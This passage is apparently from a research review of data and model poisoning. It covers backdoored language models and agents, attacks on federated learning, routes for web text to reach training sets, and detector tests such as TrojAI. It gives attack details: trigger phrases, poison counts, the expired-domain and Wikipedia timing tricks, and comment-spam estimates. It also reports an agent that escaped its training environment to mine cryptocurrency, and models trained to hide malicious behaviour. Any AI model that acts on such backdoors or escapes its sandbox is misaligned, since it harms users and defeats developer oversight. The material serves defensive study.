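Lai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. After reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server on 40–98% of the training prompts and 13–30% of prompts from held-out datasets. Qwen3-8B did not contact the server during the first 144 training steps, but its rate reached nearly 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate reached about 98% in the main run and 40–65% in three repeat runs.

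In one run with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97%, which a developer could mistake for success. Use of the server rose from 2% to 97% in the same run, and most of the apparent progress came from that outside help.

In a stealthier version of the attack, the model calls the server only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The attacker picks a phrase that is common in public training tasks, such as a standard instruction for multiple-choice questions, so that it appears often enough during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's call rate on held-out prompts with the phrase rose from about 1% to 30%, and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku 4.5's call rate rose to about 73% with the phrase, compared with roughly 7% without it.

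The server can also teach the model something new. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its correct answers. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation along with the answer, and the reward for the answer reinforced both. On 103 new questions about which printer to buy, the model's mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68%, without the server supplying them. When the server added insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to new coding questions rose from 6% to 72%. In a run without poisoned fine-tuning data, that share stayed at 2%.

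Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, which it described as an attempt to make it promote a product. But it still forwarded users' questions to the server in the other experiments, because a request for help with a question contains nothing that safety training would have taught it to treat as harmful. It might not refuse subtler biases either.

Several conditions have to hold for the attack to work:

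- **Enough poison.** A version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned with a lower dose, given as 2%, never developed the habit in 600 steps of the same training. The minimum is uncertain, because an appendix puts the poison in all the experiments below 1% of the fine-tuning data.
- **A helpful server.** In the experiments, the server had the correct answer to every training and test question. Real attackers could look up answers only if the developer trained on public datasets, and otherwise they would need a model better than the victim's.
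- **A behaviour that pays.** Reinforcement learning strengthens only what earns extra reward. This may be why it barely changed the backdoor in the pretraining study on agents, where the planted command solved no tasks.

The attacker also needs both a way to poison an earlier training stage and a server that the model can reach throughout the developer's reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues consider this combination hard to obtain in practice. A developer can stop the attack by blocking outside connections during training or allowing only approved ones.

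Developers don't always do so. Lai and colleagues point to Alibaba's ROME agent, which opened a connection out of its training environment and used the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Training monitoring missed this, and it was discovered only through firewall alerts. Automatic review also did poorly in the experiments. When a language model checked a sample of training records for unauthorised actions, only 1 of the 22 records it flagged contained a call to the server. A human looking specifically for strange connections would probably have noticed these calls.

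Carlini and Rando, who worked on the three pretraining studies, also co-wrote this paper, and no independent group has yet confirmed the effect. The paper's account of the timing is also partly inconsistent, because it dates the higher advantage of server-assisted answers to around step 80 but says there were none until step 144. The close match between accuracy and use of the server is better evidence for the mechanism.

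### Does the number matter, or the share?

Guo and colleagues found that attacks on reinforcement learning succeeded about as often when the clean dataset grew but the number of poisoned tasks stayed the same. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a subject, such as Catholicism, and to give very short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless, but other models fine-tuned on them often named Catholicism as their favourite religion, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

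Even a language model given a full description of the attack and its target filtered out at most 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model rewrite every answer rarely stopped the attack completely, but it helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reduction marginal. In the test with GPT-4.1 Mini and Ronald Reagan as the subject, it cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 24%.

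To test whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, researchers trained one model on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, and another on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples. The share was 40% both times, and the effect was the same. If only the number mattered, the second attack would probably have been stronger.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Draganov, Dur and colleagues report in a post about the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, that a half-poisoned, half-clean mixture had no effect. Two mixtures with only 40% poison may therefore both have had very little effect, in which case the agreement between them means little. The failed mixture is better evidence that clean data dilutes this poison, since 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones had succeeded more than half the time. However, the post does not give the number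 of poisoned examples in the mixture, which may have been lower than 5,000.

A reader of the post suggested that the trigger explains the difference. Training on clean data would not change the model's response to a rare trigger, but a general bias towards Catholicism would affect the model's behaviour everywhere, so every clean example would counteract it.

Experiments by Lai and colleagues partly support this. They needed about 3,000 poisoned examples to teach Qwen3-8B to contact the server on every prompt, but only 40 to 45 to teach it to do so in response to a trigger. They think the untriggered attack needs more examples because it has to overcome the model's habit of answering directly on every input. This shows that a model's clean habits are much harder to change broadly than narrowly, but they did not test whether adding clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed.

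The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted during pretraining are harder to explain this way. They had no trigger either, yet the amount of poisoned data seemed to matter more than its share of the training data. Perhaps clean web text compares the two brands too rarely to counteract the planted preference much. In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, the clean examples answer the same kinds of request as the poisoned ones. If so, clean data counteracts poison only to the extent that it bears on the planted behaviour, and a rare trigger is the easiest way to ensure that almost none of it does. Nobody has tested this directly.

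The effect of a given number of poisoned examples also depends on how many times the model sees each one during training. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, the same 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 21.4% after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten. Stopping after two passes lowered ordinary accuracy by only 4.5 points, so they suggest early stopping as a partial defence.

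However, longer training doesn't explain the disagreement. If both *Phantom Transfer* models were trained for the same number of passes over their data, the one with the larger dataset was trained on twice as much poisoned data but was no more affected.

Rando and Tramèr had already suggested in 2023 that the poisoning rate matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts, and their attack did use a trigger. With 3% poison and two passes of reinforcement learning, the model saw more poisoned prompts in total than with 5% and one pass, but the backdoor was weaker. However, the two runs used different reward models. With the trigger present, the reward model trained on 3% poison still picked the safer answer 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one trained on 5%. The backdoor may therefore have been weaker because the reward model was less corrupted, not because the share of poisoned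 prompts was lower.

Boisvert and colleagues' two tasks provide little evidence on whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data, because the tasks differed in many ways besides dataset size. The browsing dataset was about 11 times as large as the customer service dataset. The smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect was nearly three times as high for browsing as for customer service, but as a share of the data it was only about a quarter as high.

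A direct test would increase the clean data a hundredfold while keeping the poison and the number of passes fixed, with and without a trigger in the same model. Most of the materials exist, because Draganov and colleagues have already built a triggered version of their attack, in which a mention of Reagan brings out the fondness for Catholicism.

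## Experiments in which the model itself is altered

Researchers have tested model poisoning mainly in federated learning, where a dishonest participant sends false updates, and in finished models, where someone publishes or swaps in a tampered copy.

### How one update can outweigh many

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back an update, which is a change to every weight. The server averages the updates, applies the result and starts again with a new group. Google uses this method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. The data never leaves the phones, so the server can't check what an update is based on.

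Suppose ten phones take part in a round, and nine honest ones each propose raising a certain weight by 0.1. The tenth belongs to an attacker who wants the weight to fall by 0.5, so it proposes a change of −5.9:

(9 × 0.1 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5

Plain averaging puts no limit on the size of an update, so one participant can outweigh any number of others by sending a large enough one. If the server caps every proposed change at 0.2 in either direction, the attacker's −5.9 becomes −0.2 and the average is 0.07, so the weight still moves in the direction the honest phones proposed. Norm bounding is a defence that applies such a cap to the update as a whole.

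### Attacks under production conditions

By 2021, researchers had published several attacks that got past more elaborate defences, for example by searching for the most harmful update that the server's filter would still accept. Other attacks planted backdoors, such as one that made the model misclassify cars photographed against a striped background. Researchers disagreed about how serious these backdoors were, as the titles *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* show. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, cites both papers.

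Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy had assumed the attacker controlled 20–50% of the participants, in groups of only 50 to 100 participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

They considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who only tampers with the data on phones, and 0.01% for one who breaks into phones and rewrites their updates. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones. At the researchers' estimate of $25 each, buying that many would cost $2.5 million. These are the accuracies they report for a server that uses plain averaging:

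| Task | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The 10-point loss on handwritten characters is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports a loss of about 2 points. With norm bounding or another defence, the loss was at most about 1 point on every task.

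Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because the server rarely picks a compromised phone. How rarely depends on the number of participants per round, which was 25 to 50 in their simulations. With 50 participants and 0.01% of phones compromised, about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone. They note that production systems may use up to 5,000 participants per round. At the same rate of compromise, about 39% of those rounds would include one. A single false update can be enough to ruin a model that has no cap, so the finding that a simple cap works is more reassuring than the finding about plain averaging.

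The study covers only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, which honest updates may do little to correct. The researchers assumed that the service keeps out fake accounts. They did not test false updates in the case of banks or hospitals that train a model together, arguing that it was unrealistic for an attacker to break into a participant and stay there.

### Publishing a tampered model

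Someone who publishes a finished model has full control over it, unlike a dishonest participant in federated learning, whose updates are combined with everyone else's. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

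*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, is a detailed test of tampered checkpoints. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a mixture of clean and poisoned coding tasks. When the agent encountered the trigger during a task, it was meant to run a command that deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or let the attacker into the computer. An attempt counted as a success only if the command ran and had its intended effect.

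The attack needed many poisoned examples. In five software projects unlike the training tasks, it succeeded 84–95% of the time with 50 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and 33–63% of the time with 25. It never succeeded with ten or fewer, though the researchers tested those amounts with only one of the three commands. On tasks like those in training, it succeeded at least 86% of the time even with 25, so testing only on familiar tasks would have made the attack look much more reliable than it was.

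Fine-tuning also made both models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers used reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair the damage. The backdoor remained intact, with a success rate of up to 96.2%. The researchers write that the repair recovered most or all of the lost performance, but the evidence for this is clearer for the smaller model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, the larger model scored 54.3% before the attack, 47.4% after fine-tuning and 47.3% after the repair. It came close to its original score only when the researchers excluded attempts that ran out of time.

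The attack has other limits. Its success rate was 91–97% in Claude Code, the agent software used to create the poisoned examples, but 37–63% in Codex, a rival product. The researchers did not consider users who step in while the agent works, and a user who approves every command might notice a strange one. The backdoor also depended on the model mentioning the trigger in its written reasoning, so anyone monitoring that reasoning would have a good chance of noticing the backdoor. When the poisoned examples lacked such reasoning, the success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less.

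An attacker can reduce the chance of discovery by training the model to conceal its malicious behaviour. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter model that used a date as the trigger. They write that the model stayed state-of-the-art on harmless tasks, but their results show some large losses. Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and from 0.79 to 0.66 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. A user who compared it with the original model would have reason to be suspicious.

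These attacks don't require a large laboratory. Pallakonda and colleagues used four data-centre graphics processors, and Syros and colleagues used between one and four at each stage. A test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, suggests that they can cost even less. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from July, she poisoned open-weight models in an hour for less than $100, though these figures don't show how reliably the attack works. The report's headline also says that larger models are more at risk, but the controlled experiments on model size gave mixed results.

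### Editing the weights without training

An attacker can also change a few weights directly, as Vyas and colleagues did with Atari agents. In *Lazare, veni foras*, another study from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful command in language model agents by editing fewer than ten neurons. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger produced the command at least 98.8% of the time, and the command never appeared in the harmless test cases. The researchers describe Qwen3.6-27B as "equally vulnerable", but the attack on it succeeded 51% of the time with 23 examples to prepare the edit and 84% with about 2,400.

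The attacker must be able to change the weights before the victim uses them, either as an insider or by publishing an altered copy. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Such an edit no longer requires much expertise. Zeng and colleagues report that an AI coding agent discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had two commercial AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edit five open models that interpret images and have roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. Three of the five check images for unsafe content, and the other two answer questions about text in pictures. The trigger was a change to the image too faint for a person to see.

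Each completed run cost between $10 and $30, and an Anthropic safety filter stopped one of the eight runs. In the screening models, the trigger changed an image's rating from unsafe to safe 93–100% of the time. In the other two, it produced the attacker's chosen answer 78–100% of the time. The lowest rate came from scanned receipts, where the trigger often failed to produce the exact answer on tall, narrow images but still kept the model from answering correctly. Performance on ordinary images hardly changed.

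Dabholkar and colleagues also stored the edited models at lower numerical precision, which many users do to save memory. In most cases this either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's ordinary answers. The paper's main text reports no test of further training or of the recompression that many websites automatically apply to uploaded images, either of which might disable the backdoor.

### Can a buyer find the change?

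*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that model-sharing sites scan for malicious files, which attackers have uploaded in the past, but not for behaviour stored in the weights. It adds that no scanner could recognise such behaviour before the trigger appears. This looks too pessimistic for edited weights. An AI agent that could only read the weights flagged all seven models edited by Dabholkar and colleagues and none of the clean ones. A detector built by Zeng and colleagues, also without access to the original model, caught 91.4% of edited models but wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones, which would mean about 970 false alarms on a site with 10,000 clean models.

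These results apply to edits that change a few weights a lot. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so a backdoor planted that way may leave no such mark. Dabholkar and colleagues also did not ask their editing agents to hide their edits from an audit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple networks, a supplier can hide a backdoor completely.

### How the access compares with data poisoning

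| Attacker | Access needed | Chance to test the attack first | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts text | A web page | Only on other models | A developer collects the text, and the behaviour survives all later training |
| Contractor or dataset supplier | Part of a fine-tuning dataset | Only on other models | The developer's checks miss the poison, and the behaviour survives any remaining training |
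| Federated learning participant | Many devices, if the service is large | On the shared model, when the server picks a compromised device | The false updates have an effect despite the server's defences |
| Publisher of a model | An account on a model-sharing site | On the finished model | Somebody downloads the model and uses it |
| Insider or intruder | Permission to change a developer's weights | On the finished model | The developer's checks before release miss the change |

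Publishing a model is about as easy as publishing a web page, so spies and insiders are not the only people who could distribute a tampered one. It is harder to get people to choose the attacker's copy over the original or thousands of others. Published success rates measure only how often the attack works once the victim is running the tampered model.

These experiments also provide very little evidence about attackers who can only post text. Syros and colleagues could add one poisoned example for every two clean ones, and their attack failed in unfamiliar projects when one in ten examples was poisoned. An outsider's text would probably make up far less than a thousandth of a pretraining set. Someone who alters a model can also keep trying until the attack works. For each attack on the screening models, the agents in *TrojanMaxxing* ran the target model between 2,200 and 3,600 times and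 adjusted their edits based on the results. An outsider has to write the text months before the model exists, without knowing how the developer will filter the data or what training will follow.

A tampered copy of a model affects only people who use it or something built from it, while poisoned web text in a major developer's pretraining data could affect every user of the resulting model. Poisoned web text could therefore be the greater danger, even if any one attempt is much less likely to succeed.

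## Measuring whether poison on the web reaches training data

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outsider can only put text on the web. For that text to reach the training set, a crawler has to visit the page, a program has to extract the text, and the text has to pass the developer's filters. A few studies have tried to measure how often this happens.

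### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get material into public datasets. The first is to buy expired domains that appear in an image dataset's list of web addresses, then serve different pictures to anyone who downloads the dataset later.

In 2022, the researchers checked ten datasets for expired domains and looked up what they would cost to buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains, about 6.5% for PubFig, from 2010, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M, from 2021. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, domains with 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than $1,000, because the dataset had taken nearly a year to collect.

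Such an attack only matters if people still download the datasets. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nobody's data. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled for that dataset and if at least half of its requests went to those addresses. More than 800 downloads met both conditions.

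Researchers tested the poison on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the data, made a model mislabel six of ten target pictures. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

The second attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps a bad edit even if somebody removes it minutes later. The snapshot process copied English Wikipedia's articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually tell to within about half an hour when an article would be copied. They made no edits, but used 18 months of public records of how fast editors undid changes to estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%.

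Some summaries turn this into a claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. That would require editing every article, which the researchers expected rate limits and bans to prevent.

Six of the datasets later added cryptographic hashes, and the most popular download program can now check them. However, the check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that the snapshots changed.

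Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was running advertisements on it.

### From a web comment to a training set

Language models get most of their text from sources other than Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, while about 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published an estimate for Common Crawl. They assume an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages, owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect.

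They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and measured how many would pass each stage:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |

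The last three stages together let through about 5.5% of pages. The share of all crawled pages on which a planted comment would reach the training set is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but 0.13% is the figure in its results and the one that follows from the stages.

Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in archived copies of pages with short questions and answers, rather than posting on real websites, then ran public extraction and filtering tools on the result. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the software used by 85% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that automated comments appeared in the extracted text.

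The wording of a comment seemed to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time and pages with altered comments 5.5%, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve the pass rate. This makes sense if the filters' decisions depend mostly on the rest of the page.

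Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of the training data. But 0.13% is an upper bound, because an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach it.

### How many comments would an attacker need?

A more useful question is what it would take to place the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives roughly 190,000 pages. But nearly all of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker can simply skip them. Counting only pages with comments, the number is

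250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

An automated program could do that easily. The estimate is also optimistic for the attacker, because the 3.4% includes pages that require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. If the attacker is limited to such pages, the ceiling falls from 0.13% to about 0.03%, although the number of comments needed stays the same as long as these pages survive filtering at the same rate as the others. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives, and it assumes that the crawler returns to the page.

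The figure of 250 may not carry over to comments either. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about a thirtieth as much text. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need around 8,400 comments in the training set and would have to post more than 200,000 to get that many in. Longer comments would reduce these numbers, but the comment study didn't test them. Souly and colleagues also planted gibberish, while the survival rates here are for readable questions and answers.

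So the two studies together don't demonstrate an attack, but they make it hard to argue that an outsider has no realistic way to get poison into training data.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements fails as a way to get poison into training data, although anyone can pay to put words on thousands of pages. Of more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's copies of pages, 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. None of the slots contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose content isn't part of the page's own text. The little text that did appear came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

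Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of it into pages that had passed every filter, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase the pages.

| Planted content | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
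| Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| The trigger attached to that harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore looks like a fairly good defence against backdoors with strange triggers but a poor one against plain assertions. The pretraining study on agents had its best results with ordinary prose and a trigger that looked like a normal file path. Such poison might survive rewriting better than an odd string would, but nobody has tested this.

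### Unwanted text that is already on the web

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced text that opponents of AI already serve to crawlers, rather than simulating an attack. Some of the text came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. The rest came from tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of meaningless pages.

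In Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three such sites, including 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The archives contained no such text from five other sites announced on Reddit, one of them an independent copy of Poison Fountain, so putting poison on a website doesn't guarantee that a crawler will store it.

The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. That rate, about 3%, is close to the 4% of planted comments that survived extraction and filtering in Graf and colleagues' simulation. One page is far too few to confirm an estimate, but it shows that a page from a live site can pass through crawling, extraction and filtering into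 a pretraining dataset without the researchers' help.

They also ran the tools' output through copies of three public filtering systems for text. The numbers are the percentages that survived:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
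| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

The unfiltered pages do badly partly because only 28% are in English. The same poisoned text survives about half the time under one system and once in a thousand times under another. Graf and colleagues' 5.5% comes from Dolma 3's filters alone, so it could be far off for a different developer.

None of the systems removed Poison Fountain's text because it was wrong. Most of the rejections came from one rule about words without letters, which rejected real technical documentation even more often. A fourth system, for computer code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output and 95.0% of real code, although about two thirds of the poisoned samples contained errors. That test assumes somebody uploads the code to a public repository, where a developer could collect it. Data from three published poisoning attacks also passed the filters, at rates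 within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. Faulty code and scattered nonsense might do very little, because they don't repeatedly pair the same trigger with the same response.

### What laboratories disclose about screening

All of these estimates rely on public filters, because the large laboratories don't let outside researchers examine theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. A developer could block most poisoning through comments by stripping them from pages before extracting the text, as Graf and colleagues suggest, but nobody outside the company would know whether it did.

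A California law now requires developers to disclose some information about their datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified them (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). Disclosures under the law have revealed little so far. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions "a variety of techniques" for processing data to improve performance and accuracy, but does not mention poisoning. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the specific datasets it used.

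Anthropic has been more open about the risk. In its risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, it concedes that its safeguards could be somewhat less effective if a competent attacker had poisoned the model, because the poison might include detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate. Anthropic also says these instructions might not help much, since the model would still have to adapt to situations the attacker hadn't foreseen. The safeguards, such as monitoring and code review, are meant to catch a misbehaving model, not to keep poison out of its training data.

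Laboratories may well screen for poison without saying so, because publishing the details would help attackers evade the screening. They can screen pretraining data for other content. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The filtering cut the models' accuracy above random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge and left their useful abilities intact. A classifier can recognise weapons information by its subject, but a planted comment that praises one car maker over another shares its subject with millions of honest comments and looks much like them.

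## Blind tests of methods for detecting backdoors

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. That is reassuring only if the detectors would have detected one. Nobody has a collection of models backdoored in real attacks, so the only way to check is a blind test on models with backdoors planted for the purpose.

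### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI ran blind tests of backdoor detection methods from 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Test teams, mainly from the standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models and put a backdoor (a "trojan") in about half of them. Contractors then wrote programs that estimated the probability that a given model had a backdoor.

Most rounds divided the models into three sets. The contractors received one set to learn from, with labels showing which models had backdoors. NIST kept a second set secret and ran the contractors' programs on it offline, on its own machines, so nobody could examine a model by hand or adjust a program during the test. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and keep whatever raised their score, which gradually fits a detector to the secret models. NIST used the third set to check for this.

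The main score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The early rounds used image classifiers with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later ones covered object detection, text, malware detection, reinforcement learning agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The testers also made the triggers harder to find. Some polygons worked only on one kind of object or in one part of the image, and some triggers were colour filters over the whole image.

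The contractors never saw the secret models, but they knew NIST had made them in much the same way as the example models they had learned from. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has no similarly made examples to learn from.

### Two ways to look for a backdoor

In weight analysis, a program computes statistics on a model's weights, such as their average, spread and largest values. It then learns from labelled examples which patterns go with a backdoor. This is fast and doesn't require running the model.

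Classifying models by their weights works best when all the models started from the same weights. The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing the network's output, so two networks trained separately are hard to compare weight by weight. One team's classifier scored 0.96 to 1.00 on image models fine-tuned from public ones. On four sets of models trained from random weights, which came from a different competition, it scored between 0.44 and 1.00. Sorting the weights by size first raised the lowest of those scores to 0.90, but reduced one of the scores on fine-tuned models from 1.00 to 0.80.

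A backdoor is also easier to hide in a large model, because many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect. In one comparison on a fixed dataset, detection got worse as model size increased.

The other approach, trigger reconstruction, searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Suppose a classifier recognises ten kinds of road sign. For each kind, the program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for any picture. If nine answers need a patch covering a quarter of the picture and the tenth needs only a few pixels, the tenth is suspicious. This approach takes far more computation than the first, and a search for small patches may miss a trigger that is a filter over the whole image. Reese and colleagues still consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially on larger models.

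### Scores by type of model

These are AUC scores that the contractors reported for two kinds of weight analysis, with the best other result they cited for comparison.

| Type of model | Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on the weights | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | August 2022 | Not given | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | Not given | 0.99 | 0.96 |
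| Malware in PDF files | December 2022 | 0.99 | Not given | Not given |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Agent in a fixed lava grid | July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Agent in a random lava grid | August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Malware in Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 | Not given | Not given |
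| Malware in network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | Not given | Not given |

According to Reese and colleagues, adapting a detector to a new domain took the teams a lot of work. The table suggests that detectors can transfer poorly even within a domain, since the linear classifier fell from 0.96 to 0.52 between two rounds of object detection six months apart. Another team, whose method also failed in the second round, suspected that the wider range of triggers in that round left no consistent mark on the weights.

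The scores for reinforcement learning agents were very high, but the agents were small networks in simple grid worlds, and the contractors had more than 200 labelled examples to learn from in each round. The programme later added an agent that needs a memory and a simulated wheeled robot. None of these tests closely resembles checking a commercial robot for which the buyer has no comparable models.

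Overfitting, where a detector learns peculiarities of its examples instead of general signs of a backdoor, was a constant concern. The drop in the last row may be partly due to fewer examples, since the contractors had 48 models to learn from in that round and 120 in each of the two earlier malware rounds, but the networks were also larger. Over time the testers released fewer examples, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned model, to push the teams towards detectors that work more generally.

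### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained classifier may keep mistaking one kind of object for another, which looks much like a backdoor to a detector. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model, have a similar effect. To distinguish these from real backdoors, the testers made their models as accurate as possible and fairly resistant to adversarial examples, and the contractors added their own filters.

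Some of the faults were real weaknesses, because an attacker can exploit a false shortcut that a model has learned by itself just as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a "natural trojan".

This limits what we can learn about real attacks from a detector. Even if it reconstructs a patch that reliably fools a downloaded model, the patch doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model. Showing that would take other evidence, such as the poisoned data or a record of who changed the weights. Whether someone planted the flaw matters less to a buyer who only wants a safe model, and the same tools can help find ordinary flaws.

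### Language models in TrojAI

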